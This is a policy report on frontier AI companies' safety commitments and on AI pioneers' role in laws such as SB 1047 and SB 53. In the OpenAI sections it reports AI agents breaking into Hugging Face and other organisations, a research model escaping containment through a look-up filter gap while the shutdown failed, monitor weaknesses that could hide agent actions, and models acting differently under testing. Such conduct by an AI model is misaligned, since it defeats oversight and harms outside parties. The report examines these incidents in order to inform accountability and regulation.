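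Most signatories of the Seoul commitments seem to have published a safety framework. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 12 companies with such frameworks. It can be harder to settle whether a company has kept a promise to be open. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's safety information until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was keeping them.

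### Computing power and weapons

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem of controlling superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team. The pledge could mean a fifth of those chips for the whole period or a fifth of their output spread over four years. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many chips it had.

After both leaders had resigned in May 2024, people familiar with the team's work supported Leike's complaint about computing power, telling Fortune that the team had never come close to receiving the promised share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute their account. But the case counts heavily against the idea that having responsible people inside a company is enough, because one of OpenAI's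 founders co-led the team and still could not get the promised computing power.

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed both promises in February 2025.

Demis Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law, which are much harder to check than a ban. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders had reportedly insisted that the military should never use their technology.

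International competition and armies' interest in AI were both foreseeable in 2018, and a ban on weapons work matters only when an army wants to pay for that work. This is true even if one agrees with Hassabis that democracies need strong defences.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known safety framework and the first of its kind. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. Anthropic promised to pause a model's development and release if the model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

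Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The company had found it surprisingly hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights against the most capable spy agencies, were also more than any single company could achieve.

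The most important reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

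Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now promises to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It presents more demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals it describes as non-binding. If a competitor has better protections, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar.

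People disagree about whether this broke a promise. The second version of the policy had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. But the clause was in a footnote, and the company did little to correct people who thought the promise was firm. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the promise as depending on other companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change goes back on many commitments and treats it as a matter of trust.

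Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to think it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. This is a reasonable defence of the new policy but also a serious criticism of the old one. Any recruit who followed Amodei's advice and told rival companies about the pause promise helped to advertise a commitment that Anthropic later withdrew.

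The change matters most for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 replaced this with a much higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and no longer required a written argument. Anthropic kept revising the policy and had reached version 3.4 by July, according to its own list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that the company had changed the threshold for automated research again. Amodei's assurance in November that Anthropic would stop if nobody could build AI safely did not include a threshold.

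Anthropic has met at least one of the Roadmap's goals. It aimed to build, by January 2027, an automated method that would match all the outsiders it pays to look for ways around its safeguards on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

### OpenAI's two pauses

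OpenAI was less closely associated with a promise to pause, but it paused twice in 2026. On 18 August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, but its models had also broken into other organisations.

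According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's new rules would have automated monitors raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Staff would then have to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitors add about 20 per cent to the computing needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

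On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filter on internet address look-ups and used it to consult an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI therefore kept its promise to detect such behaviour quickly, but it did not keep its promise to stop it, because the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

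OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI decided not to continue training the model that had escaped and planned to train a new one instead.

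OpenAI's 11-day pause was short, but it delayed the company's most valuable work, and no law required it. The pause is better evidence of good faith than any published principle. But it came after a series of embarrassing incidents and while a senator and several states were investigating the company, so conscience may not have been the only motive. OpenAI also decided for itself when its fixes were good enough.

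Earlier in the year, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, and the safety group Redwood Research had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but Reuters noted in October that the two groups had not verified this.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI also proposed that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear power stations. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", because each more capable model may behave in ways that nobody expected.

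By 18 November, OpenAI had partly done this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Models are trained offline, and a training run should stop automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. These measures directly address the fault of 20 September, but OpenAI also thought in August that it had a working way to stop.

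### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

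Evaluators traditionally tested a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, but its argument is sound, because evaluators cannot inspect a laboratory's monitoring by testing a finished model.

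Anthropic started quickly, announcing on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The company has repeatedly changed its threshold for this acceleration. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and described in general terms what was missing.

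Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research could worsen the race that Amodei wants to slow. But readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, so METR's independence is very important.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

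The criticism is strongest where Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Supervisors work for the state, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. METR had earlier been more modest, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it provided meaningful oversight. Still, its evaluators can find faults that a company has missed, as they did at OpenAI. They can also tell the public when the company withholds something, which outsiders could not know before.

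### The record by December 2026

| Promise | Date | Who checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight White House commitments | 2023–2024 | No official body | Public evidence for 53 per cent on average |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power for controlling superintelligence | July 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI broke up the team in 2024; insiders say it never got the chips |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework and hold back models that are too risky | May 2024 | The companies | Most published one; no outside body checks the thresholds |
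| Google: no AI for weapons | June 2018 | Google | Google withdrew it in February 2025 |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | September 2023 | Anthropic | Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 |
| OpenAI: stop suspicious runs promptly | August 2026 | OpenAI | Failed on 20 September; OpenAI has since added stronger controls |
| OpenAI: safety documentation before frontier training continues | September 2026 | OpenAI | Reviews at each stage; rigorous safety cases remain a goal |
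| Anthropic: embedded outside evaluators | September 2026 | METR | Began by 15 October; Anthropic withheld much of the evidence |

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a broader comparison, in which a panel of outside experts grades companies on their risk assessments, safety frameworks, information sharing and other practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of superintelligent AI.

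The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so it is independent of the companies but not neutral. Its grades predate Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's pauses. They are still a useful check on the White House study, in which Meta scored at least 60 per cent, because a company can publish something on most subjects without persuading experts that its precautions are good.

### Speed against competition

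The best argument for self-governance is that companies can act faster than legislators. OpenAI paused and rebuilt its safeguards within two weeks in September, and Anthropic had evaluators working about a month after promising them. Company staff also know which filter failed and can change it the same day.

Companies can also try out rules that governments later adopt. OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced safety frameworks within months of the first version of Anthropic's, which theirs resembled, and California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices met the Californian and European requirements. California can also seek penalties from a large developer that does not follow its own framework. This addresses the complaint that nobody checks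 whether companies keep their commitments, but the company still writes the framework and may change it if it publishes its reasons.

The main objection to voluntary promises is that they give way under competition. Anthropic's pause and Google's weapons pledge both support this objection, because both companies named competition as a reason for changing them. OpenAI's computing pledge probably does too, since chips used for safety research cannot also train or run products. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies have such exceptions, one release without those safeguards can allow all of them to lower their standards.

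AI companies do not always give in to competitive pressure. Anthropic gave up government business in February 2026 by refusing the military unrestricted use of its AI, though it dropped its promise to pause in the same month. In September, OpenAI declared that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework, which required stronger safeguards, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. A company that cared only about speed would have had good reason to find that the model fell just short of that level.

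The promises that companies kept most reliably were to publish documents, while keeping the ones they dropped would have meant giving up chips, contracts or time. Leaders' good intentions don't fully explain which promises were kept, since Anthropic's leaders still say they fear a catastrophe but withdrew their commitment to pause. They argued that one company cannot safely stop alone. That is a reason to want rules that bind every developer, and Williams and Freund complained in early 2026 that Anthropic was not pushing for them hard enough. By the autumn, both Amodei and OpenAI were asking for such rules. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do.

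## How lawmakers have used the pioneers' statements

AI leaders were asking for binding rules long before Amodei and OpenAI did so in the autumn of 2026. Altman asked the US Senate for them in May 2023, and lawmakers have quoted, consulted and appointed AI pioneers ever since. A pioneer's words can enter lawmaking in four ways:

- **Testimony.** A scientist answers lawmakers' questions at a hearing or briefing.
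- **Endorsement.** A scientist supports a particular bill, and its author uses that support to win votes.
- **Opposition.** A scientist criticises a bill, and its opponents use the criticism to stop it or weaken it.
- **Drafting.** A scientist helps to write the rules, or a report that legislators turn into rules.

### Testimony in Congress in 2023

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman for specific reforms, and Altman proposed three. First, a new agency would license the development of the most capable AI and withdraw the licence from any company that broke the rules. Second, companies would have to meet safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Third, independent experts would check that companies complied. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman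 said he loved his current job.

Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July:

- **Amodei** warned that within two or three years AI might allow many more people to carry out large biological attacks. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain, from chips to finished models, to require tests of powerful new models, and to pay for research on how to test them.
- **Bengio** asked for national and international rules, far more research on safety, and research on defences against AI systems that escape control.
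- **Russell** wanted a regulator that could order dangerous systems off the market. He also proposed a compulsory kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself.

Congress enacted none of these proposals. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework in September 2023 that included a licensing body much like the one Altman had proposed, but it never became law either. Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

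Three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Russell told senators in a public hearing to prepare for AI systems that break into other computers. Legislators therefore have even less excuse than the pioneers to say that no one could have known.

### Hinton's briefing of senators in September 2026

Hinton spoke to senators on 16 September 2026 at a bipartisan briefing that Bernie Sanders convened on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI (quoted in Axios). According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), the other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

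The briefing was private, so senators could ask basic questions more freely, but nobody outside can check what they heard or how they responded. The public knows mainly what Hinton chose to repeat. He told reporters that perhaps only a year remained to put safety measures in place before people lost control completely. Anadolu Agency's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton'dan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that he gave two reasons: many researchers now expected superintelligence within a few years, after earlier estimates of 30 to 50 years and then 10 to 20, and AI had begun to design better AI.

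Ma reports that Hinton later told the Atlantic the argument that had resonated with the senators was a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. The comparison also applies to AI systems that are not yet on sale, because the FDA supervises trials of medicines before they reach the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face at that stage, during internal testing. Hinton thought the companies' own calls to slow down were better than nothing but not enough, and wanted the government to have independent evaluators test the models.

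It is hard to find anything the briefing changed. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). The bill resembles the prohibition that Hinton and Bengio called for in October 2025, so their earlier statement may have influenced it.

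In the same week, a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports that a single objection from another Republican stopped it. Hinton told CNN that a kill switch would not work in the long run, although Russell had asked for one in 2023. Both could be right, because a switch that works on today's agents may fail against much more intelligent ones.

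Two weeks later Hawley chaired a public hearing at which Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI forecaster, testified. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave companies about a 50 per cent chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. Senators had plenty of expert advice that month but little time to legislate. The Senate was on holiday until 14 September, as Irwin (2026) noted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, and elections followed in early November.

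### What SB 1047 would have required

California's legislature went much further than Congress. It had already passed a resolution in 2018 endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers had agreed on at a 2017 meeting. Hassabis was among those who endorsed them. The principles included avoiding an AI arms race and not cutting corners on safety, but they were guiding values and didn't require companies to change anything.

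Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have imposed real duties. It applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations, about ten times as many as any model of the time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out the June version, in which a developer had to do the following:

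1. **Before training**, protect the model against theft, make sure that it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol that specified the tests it would run.
2. **Before using or releasing the model**, assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and add reasonable safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.
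3. **If an unreasonable risk remained**, keep the model from the public.
4. **Afterwards**, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, have an accredited outside auditor certify that it complied.

Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would have had to check who their customers were and whether they meant to train such a model. A new state board would have overseen the system. California's attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

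Wiener softened the bill in August. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar legal standard, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the attorney general could now seek penalties only after actual harm or during an imminent threat to public safety.

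### How the extinction statement became an argument for a bill

The Center for AI Safety, which published the 22-word statement on extinction risk in 2023, has a political arm that co-sponsored SB 1047. The Assembly committee's analysts quoted the statement in full in their June report to members. They called Hinton and Bengio "godfathers" of modern AI and listed Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Sutskever among the executives who had signed. They concluded that the need to respond to the potential harms "now is evident".

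The analysts also changed the statement's meaning. They wrote that it highlighted the risk "posed by unethical AI development", but the statement does not mention ethics or development. In Entman's terms, the analysts added the cause and the moral judgement that it had left out, and the bill added the remedy.

Altman had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and an official document used his name to support SB 1047, a bill that his company went on to oppose. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI argued that the federal government should deal with national security threats such as biological weapons. Altman was not necessarily being inconsistent, because the statement did not commit him to any law. His Senate testimony would have given the analysts better evidence, because there he had asked for a stricter system than SB 1047.

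### "Godfathers" for the bill, a "godmother" against it

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig endorsed the bill on 7 August 2024. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that the bill would not require a company to get a government agency's permission before training a model.

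When the Assembly passed Senator Scott Wiener's AI bill by 49 votes to 15, his office publicised Hinton's and Bengio's support in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, which introduces them as the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Hinton's statement there begins with his work "forty years ago" on early versions of the algorithms behind ChatGPT, and adds that nobody, himself included, would have predicted how far AI would progress. In his interviews about regret, Hinton uses this lack of foresight to defend himself. Wiener's office used it as a reason to legislate, and cited Hinton's part in creating AI as a credential.

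Wiener called the bill "light touch", while Hinton wanted legislation "with real teeth". Both descriptions are partly true, since the bill would have affected only a few companies but could have cost them a great deal. They were also addressing different worries, as Wiener had to reassure colleagues who feared for California's economy and Hinton wanted to show that the danger justified more than voluntary promises.

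The day before the professors' letter, Li had attacked the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). She argued that its penalties and its restrictions on open models would discourage companies from sharing their work, which would most hurt those already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine, expressing "enormous respect" for her science but calling the bill a measured first step.

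Li's warning that developers would have to build a kill switch into open models was out of date. The June amendments had limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer still controlled, and the committee's analysts had written that open-source users could "rest easy".

Her worry about responsibility for other people's changes was stronger. The June version could hold the original developer responsible for a model that someone else had retrained with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. The analysts themselves doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of such a model. But a developer cannot recall published weights, so this difficulty is a reason to draft the duty carefully rather than drop it.

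Ng and LeCun opposed SB-1047 because they thought the law should regulate uses of AI, not research. Ng told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but that "unfortunately SB-1047 is not one of them."

Opponents of SB 1047 drew attention to Li's article. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, summarised it for its members in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited it when she came out against the bill. Lovely, a critic of the veto, quotes Pelosi in *With Newsom’s veto, big tech beats democracy* as describing Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". Lovely complains that neither the article nor the politicians who cited it mentioned Li's AI company or its backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

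Andreessen Horowitz (2024) was also fighting the bill, and had told Wiener four days before Li's article that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Readers should have known about Li's connection to the firm, but it does not show that money shaped her opinion. Her opinion fits her long campaign for university research. Academics from seven University of California campuses also wrote against the bill, according to CalChamber (2024).

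The companies were divided too. Google and Meta joined OpenAI in opposing the bill. KQED reported that Anthropic would not support it without amendments. After Wiener made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Courthouse News reported that Elon Musk supported the bill.

Legislators could not simply follow the experts, because supporters of the bill could cite two "godfathers" of AI and opponents could cite a "godmother". These titles were also no evidence of who understood Californian liability law.

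### The veto and Li's expert group

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons. First, the bill covered only the largest models, which could give people "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Second, it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

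Newsom did not name any scientists. His second reason is close to Ng's argument about uses, but he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", as Bengio and Hinton had been telling him. He also wrote that any solution had to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

Governor Newsom began his argument in the veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The month before, he had signed an agreement with Nvidia on AI training. These facts do not show why he vetoed the bill, but scientific advice was only one of the things he was dealing with.

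On the same day, Newsom's office announced who would help supply the missing analysis. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) names Li first, calling her "the 'godmother of AI'". Her co-leaders were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom LawZero later appointed to its board. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her company, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

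The governor had just rejected the bill, so he could hardly ask its best-known supporters to design the replacement, but he could have included one of them. The group recommended more than the minimal action that his choice of members had suggested. It released a draft in March 2025 and, after public comments, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The final version acknowledged that evidence of AI's contribution to biological and other weapons, and to loss of control, had grown since March.

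The report did not take a position on particular bills. Its main advice, much of which the legislature's analysts later quoted, was as follows:

- **Marginal risk.** Lawmakers should ask whether AI adds to the dangers people already accept from older technology, such as search engines.
- **Disclosure.** Companies know most about their models' risks, so they should share what they know. The group cited tobacco companies, which had concealed their own research on the harm smoking does.
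- **Incident reports.** Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to.
- **Outside evaluation.** Independent experts should be able to test what companies report about safety.
- **Adjustable thresholds.** No single number, such as the amount of computing power, can identify every dangerous model, so lawmakers should be able to change both the number and what it measures.

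Li's group also warned that capable systems might learn to deceive people and evade oversight, and said policy should therefore cover testing inside companies. OpenAI's agents showed this risk in practice about a year later.

### What survived in SB 53

Wiener turned much of the report into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The Assembly committee's analysts named three influences on the bill: SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the report by Li's group. Their analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

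| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Models above 10^26 calculations that cost over $100 million | Models above 10^26 calculations; full duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal standard of care | Must be published and followed, but the company sets its content |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; the company publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
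| Outside audit | Compulsory | Voluntary; the company discloses how far it used outsiders |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing centre | Planned | Planned, if the legislature funds it |

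If a company spent $1 billion on the computing power to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for its first violation. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million.

The official account of the new law's origin is fair but incomplete. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as building on the experts' recommendations. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were a little more reserved, writing there that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report. They had good reason to be, because legislators had weakened the bill "to address opposition concerns", in the analysts' words. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030 and set penalties of up to $10 million, but neither provision became law.

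The most revealing cut was the audit requirement, which the legislature removed when businesses objected. Altman had asked for independent audits in 2023, SB 1047 required them with Hinton's and Bengio's support, and Li's group had stressed outside evaluation. Scientists who disagreed about almost everything else in SB 1047 supported some form of outside check.

SB 53 counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. SB 1047's June version would have fit the attack better, because it covered a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Lawyers could still have argued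 about the risk under either law. SB 1047 would also have required a working shutdown before training began, and OpenAI turned out not to have one on 20 September 2026.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 became law. It requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and forbids them to mislead the public about catastrophic risks. For people who wanted binding rules, it was a gain over the voluntary promises of 2023.

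### Bengio as a drafter

Bengio has had more direct influence on official texts in Europe. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but does not specify in detail how. The European Commission therefore asked independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, and Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk.

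The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and they must report serious incidents. With some exceptions, they must also bring in outside evaluators, a check that California's legislators removed.

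Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But a company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act. The code and the White House commitments both began as promises, but these rules make the code much firmer.

Bengio helped turn a general duty into steps that engineers can follow and inspectors can check, but the chapter was not his work alone. Other experts chaired the groups on risk assessment and governance, companies commented on every draft, and the AI Act already mentioned problems of control.

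He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the British summit of November 2023. It reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations supported the second edition, but the United States, which had supported the first, did not.

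The 2026 edition found that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes pre-release tests less reliable. It also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But the report recommends no particular policy. Bengio can sign a letter calling for a ban on superintelligence as an individual, but as chair he has to describe evidence that governments with very different policies will accept.

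That restraint has made the report useful to lawmakers. In their analysis of SB 53, California's analysts used the 2025 edition's three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They also quoted its "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may prove unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late. Bengio makes the same argument with the story of Fermi and Szilard, but here it had the authority of an intergovernmental report.

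The same analysts were less careful with company leaders. They wrote that Altman had said artificial general intelligence could be "a few thousand days" away. In the blog post they cite, Altman was writing about superintelligence and added that it might take longer, but his forecast was used as evidence for a law without that qualification.

### How much difference did the pioneers make?

| Measure | Pioneers' part | Outcome |
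|---|---|---|
| US licensing agency (2023) | Altman proposed it in testimony | Congress never created it |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Hinton, Bengio and Russell for; Li, LeCun and Ng against | Passed, then vetoed |
| California SB 813 (2025) | Hinton, Bengio and Russell for | Did not become law that year |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Based partly on the report Li helped to lead | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Hinton and Bengio for | Law, after the governor had it weakened |
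| EU code of practice (2025) | Bengio helped to lead the drafting | In use, backed by the AI Act |
| US ban on superintelligence (2026) | Resembles a demand by Hinton and Bengio | Not law |

The pioneers' endorsements have a poor record of getting bills passed intact. SB 813 would have let independent organisations certify AI developers as safe. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet", but it did not pass in 2025. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to drop that ban and cut the penalties, which brought it closer to SB 53.

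The endorsements may still have helped. Hinton and Bengio tend to support stricter bills, which would face more resistance whoever backed them. SB 1047 might have failed earlier without their support, but the California Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, before the professors wrote their letter, so the letter did not influence that vote. Seven cases are far too few to separate the effect of a famous supporter from the effect of a bill's contents.

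A bill's content seems to matter more than which pioneers were involved. Both states kept duties to publish safety plans and report incidents but dropped bans on releasing dangerous models. California did so with Li's group advising the governor, and New York did so with Hinton and Bengio supporting the bill. As with the companies' voluntary promises, publishing costs a company little, but a ban could stop it from selling a product on which it has spent a billion dollars.

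Opposing a bill is easier than endorsing one because an opponent only has to persuade one person with a veto, or give that person a respectable reason for a decision already made. Li's article probably at least provided such a reason. Her later work on the report had a clearer effect, because readers can trace its recommendations into the text of SB 53. The evidence for Bengio's influence in Europe is of the same kind. Both had the most effect when an institution had already decided to write rules and needed someone to work out the details.

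Lobbying explains much of the rest. Pluribus News described a "lobbying blitz" by both sides before the SB 1047 veto. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* lists eight groups, including the technology trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress. Members of Congress from Newsom's own party also wrote to him opposing the bill. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". By contrast, Anthropic supported SB 53, and the state Chamber of Commerce was willing to drop its opposition if legislators amended the bill further.

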